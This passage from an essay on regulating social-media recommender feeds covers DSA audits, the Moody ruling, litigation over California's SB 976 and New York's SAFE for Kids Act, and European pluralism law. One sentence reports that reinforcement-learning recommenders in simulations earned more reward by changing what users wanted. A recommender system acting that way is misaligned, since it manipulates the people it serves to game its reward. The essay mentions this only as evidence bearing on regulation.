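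Platforms hire their own DSA auditors, much as the Gujarat plants did. But a chimney reading can be checked against a correct value, and no such value exists for "reasonable" mitigation of a systemic risk. The Gujarat result is therefore better evidence for auditing a countable limit, such as three dieting videos an hour, than for auditing a company's judgement.

The last objection is that audits entrench rules based on whatever is easy to measure. Albert argues that even a critical audit can reduce a new kind of problem to a checklist of documents and internal controls. The European audit results described earlier give some support to this, since auditors were much harsher on late notifications than on systemic risks.

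One reply is to vary the test. Suppose a regulator lists ten measures of repetition and the auditor picks three at random each year, after the platform has set up its feed. A platform that meets only four of the ten has a 4 in 120 chance of passing, or about 3%. A platform that neglects just one measure still passes 70% of the time, so this method detects broad neglect better than a single gap. It is the weakest of the four replies because no trial has tested it.

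### Can the state make a company explain its feed?

American companies also object that forcing a platform to explain its editorial choices forces it to speak. Goldman (2024), a law professor, took the companies' side on this point in *Moody*. The Supreme Court tests whether such requirements unduly burden expression, and it left the lower courts to apply that test to Florida's and Texas's laws.

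Courts have ruled both for and against similar laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In New York, a federal judge dismissed X's challenge to a law that requires platforms to disclose details of their moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

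An audit could avoid some of the difficulty. Requiring a company to tell an examiner confidentially how many dieting videos it shows per hour probably burdens its speech less than requiring it to declare publicly what counts as hateful. This is an inference from these cases, and a court could still object if the audit were a way to pressure the company over its editorial choices.

### What *Moody* ruled out and what it left open

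The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts have long applied it to people who select other people's speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. Florida had argued that a few owners dominated the news and that readers deserved more variety. The Court had some sympathy with that concern but would not let the state override editors' decisions about what to print.

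*Moody* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The Texas law prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views they expressed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had considered only the main feeds of the biggest platforms and not services such as direct messages or email. But it said Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to those feeds. The Court reasoned that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their content standards, and that a state may not restrict speech "to improve or better balance the speech market".

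That passage is a serious obstacle to a diversity rule. If a state required a third of the political videos in every feed to come from the other side, it would be doing to platforms what Florida tried to do to newspapers. According to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Ruling Underscores Importance of Free Speech Online*, the decision generally bars governments from compelling companies to carry speech, even to increase the diversity of viewpoints.

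The Court did mention that in the 1990s it had upheld a federal requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, because the purpose was to preserve local broadcasting and had nothing to do with what the stations broadcast. A state could try to defend a limit on repetition in a similar way, as a health measure that applies equally to every theme. A cap on dieting videos alone would be harder to defend, because US courts are usually most sceptical of laws that single out a subject.

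In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to content standards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes the concurrence on this point by Justice Barrett, who also joined the majority. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their judgement even though the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

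Lower courts have begun to use this opening. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that judges cited it in cases by the District of Columbia against Meta and by New York against TikTok.

### California's "mirror"

California's SB 976 has prompted the fullest discussion so far of whether audits should be compulsory. The law covers feeds that recommend users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform needs a parent's consent to show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor, and from January 2027 it must also assess users' ages. Parents must be able to limit the time a child spends on the feed, with a default of one hour a day. Posts from creators the viewer has expressly asked to see are exempt.

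NetChoice's first challenge largely failed. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the restrictions on feeds, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*. The court held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of individual members, because those claims depend on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. Meta (2025) argued that its feeds are "not unlike traditional media curated by human editors", borrowing a phrase from the Ninth Circuit.

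On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the law while the cases continue, giving his reasons in the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Each company had said that its feed carries a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting, because a model predicts it from each user's behaviour. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A feed fills with cat videos because the model predicts that the user will watch them, regardless of the opinions of the company's directors.

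He also rejected the argument that employees express something by choosing to maximise engagement. He held that personalisation is separate from content moderation, which the law exempts. The companies first remove what breaks their rules and then rank the rest, so California can regulate the ranking without changing those rules. Children can still find any video by searching for it.

The separation may be harder to maintain than the order suggests. YouTube makes a judgement about content when it demotes borderline videos, and a recommender without separate stages, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, can have content rules in its reward. An American company with a system like that could argue that every recommendation reflects its values. Davila anticipated part of this argument and held that including a moderation decision does not make the whole feed expressive. But the ruling still gives platforms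 a legal reason to build more of their own standards, perhaps including diversity, into the model.

The mirror comparison is also imperfect for reinforcement learning because, in the simulations described earlier, recommenders earned more reward by changing what users wanted. This does not make the feed a message, but if it happens on real platforms, it would strengthen the state's reasons for regulating them.

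Calvert (2026) calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*. Before the ruling, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argued that platforms have the same broad power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but accepted that Barrett's concurrence leaves room for exceptions. MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reports that Meta says the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" for minors.

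The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the feed provisions during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In its October brief, the state called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). Davila's order is preliminary, and he noted that more facts could change the outcome. An audit would show what each recommender is rewarded for, which is the kind of fact the Ninth Circuit asked about.

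Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, sees the order as a template for other states, but it is a template for limiting what data a feed may use. Davila stressed that SB 976 does not make platforms carry any particular message, and a state that ordered platforms to show more varied views would lose that defence.

### New York and other states

New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes a similar approach. From 25 January 2027, platforms must establish that a user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing a feed personalised with data about the user or device. They also need separate permission to send minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Feeds built from accounts a child follows can fall outside the restriction.

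NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026, asking a federal court to block the rules before they take effect, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults will have to give up privacy to keep their feeds. New York replies that it is regulating the way certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms, and that its rules require a way to prove age without a government ID. Davila's reasoning does not bind a court in New York. NetChoice may also face the problem it had in California, that a trade group cannot easily make a case on behalf of members whose algorithms differ.

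Other recent decisions have favoured the states. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed an earlier NetChoice victory, holding that the group had not shown it would probably defeat California's requirement to estimate children's ages (Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)). In June the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology blog Techdirt, fiercely criticise that decision, accusing the judges of relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the effects on children are mixed.

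### Pluralism as a reason for rules

European law expects the state to protect media pluralism. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires respect for it. The European Court of Human Rights has called the state the ultimate guarantor of pluralism since 1993, and in 2012 it held that governments have a duty to legislate for it. A European judge would ask whether a diversity rule interferes with the company's speech, as an American judge would, but also whether the public can hear a range of voices without the rule.

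Germany has applied this idea to feeds through its Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, which requires large intermediaries such as search engines and social networks to disclose the main criteria by which they select and rank content. These companies may not systematically disadvantage journalistic content by departing from those criteria without good reason, or by using criteria that unfairly hinder it. The restriction on departures only requires a company to follow its published criteria, while the ban on unfair criteria lets a regulator judge the criteria themselves.

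The pluralism argument is weaker for feeds than for broadcasting. It developed when a country had a handful of frequencies and one owner could take several of them. A video app carries millions of creators, who compete for the few places near the top of the feed. The experiments described earlier also found that a more balanced feed usually changed people's attitudes very little. Supporters can reply that pluralism is meant to stop one company from controlling access to the public, whether or not people change their minds. That reply supports rules against unfair treatment of publishers better than it supports a minimum entropy for each user.

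### When governments use the rules for themselves

A government that can order variety can define it in its own favour. The US Supreme Court found evidence of this in the record on the Texas law. On its face, the law protected every viewpoint, but its main sponsor said that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservative ideas, and the governor said on signing it that "silencing conservative views is un-American". China openly favours some content by requiring the promotion of "mainstream values".

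An accurate finding of bias can look the same to outsiders as a pretext for removing an opponent. In 2012 Moldova's regulator withdrew the licence of NIT, a television channel that supported the opposition, for repeatedly breaking a duty to give balanced political news. NIT called this political censorship. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision, partly because the law contained safeguards against abuse.

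Regulators can use a duty to prove compliance against critics by enforcing it strictly. In 2020 Hungary's Media Council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government. The breaches it cited included late reports on programming quotas that had nothing to do with politics. The European Commission took Hungary to court, arguing that the refusal was disproportionate.

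These examples come from four countries, and three concern rules on content or its balance. They suggest some precautions, though they don't show how often such rules are abused. A regulator should apply the same test to every large platform and publish all the results, and courts should be able to review the regulator's choice of themes. Political pressure can also weaken enforcement. Albert thinks the Commission has been cautious partly because it expects a backlash from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

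The decision is still political when engineers make it. Gamba and colleagues argue that choosing a recommender's objective is "a political choice embedded in a loss function", and that its technical form makes it harder to challenge. People can at least object to a published legal limit.

### Four ways to divide the authority

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
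| The platform sets the rule and checks it | YouTube's 0.5% target for borderline views | Engineers can change it quickly | The company trades safety for viewing unseen |
| The platform sets the rule and outsiders check it | DSA Articles 34, 35 and 37 | The state need not judge content | An auditor certifies a lax limit |
| The law sets an outcome and outsiders check it | A legal cap on dieting videos shown to minors | Results are comparable across platforms | The state chooses the themes |
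| The law prescribes the design | SB 976, the SAFE for Kids Act | Compliance is easy to test | The platform complies and the harm continues |

A platform that sets its own rule and checks its own compliance may do a good job, but the public has only the company's figures. Having outsiders check compliance with the company's rule solves this. They should also catch broken promises, such as an undisclosed holdout group, but they cannot help if the promise was weak.

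Setting the required outcome in law stops the company from choosing a lax limit and lets engineers find the cheapest way to comply. It also targets the harm most directly. But legislators have to choose which theme to limit and set a number with little evidence about which number is safe, and the number is hard to change once companies have built systems around it.

A tester can check compliance with the Californian and New York rules by using two accounts for 15-year-olds that follow the same creators but watch different videos. If the default feeds differ because of what each account watched, the platform has broken the rules. But a teenager who follows 30 dieting accounts can lawfully get a feed made up only of posts from those accounts. Prescribing designs may also lead platforms to offer different products in different countries. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*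 (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks quite different versions of the same platforms are almost inevitable.

American law currently pushes states towards prescribing how recommenders are designed, even though requiring an outcome would address repetition more directly. A state can defend a rule about data as having nothing to do with content, because the rule doesn't require a list of harmful themes. The EU has more freedom to set outcomes, but the draft KIDS Act also mostly regulates signals and settings, because of the limits on the EU's powers described earlier.

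### Children and adults

It is reasonable to treat children differently because parents and legislators already make many choices for them, the harms at issue are mostly to health, and a cap on dieting or self-harm videos has little to do with party politics. For minors, it seems worth the risks to set legally required outcomes on a short list of health themes, checked by auditors the company does not choose, in countries whose constitutions allow this. The list should stay short, because each new theme brings the rule closer to a judgement about opinions.

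The case for letting the state set how varied feeds must be is much weaker for adults than for teenagers. Adults can decide to read about one subject all evening, the measured benefits of balanced feeds are small, and governments are most tempted to interfere when the content is political. Requiring platforms to prove that their user controls work is easier to justify. Adults who press "not interested" have as much reason as teenagers to know that the button works, and an auditor can test it without deciding what anyone should watch.

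Rules for children also affect adults, because a platform has to know which users are children. Every adult may then have to prove their age or accept the children's feed. NetChoice's privacy complaint is strongest here, and a good age check would do more to address it than any change to the recommender.
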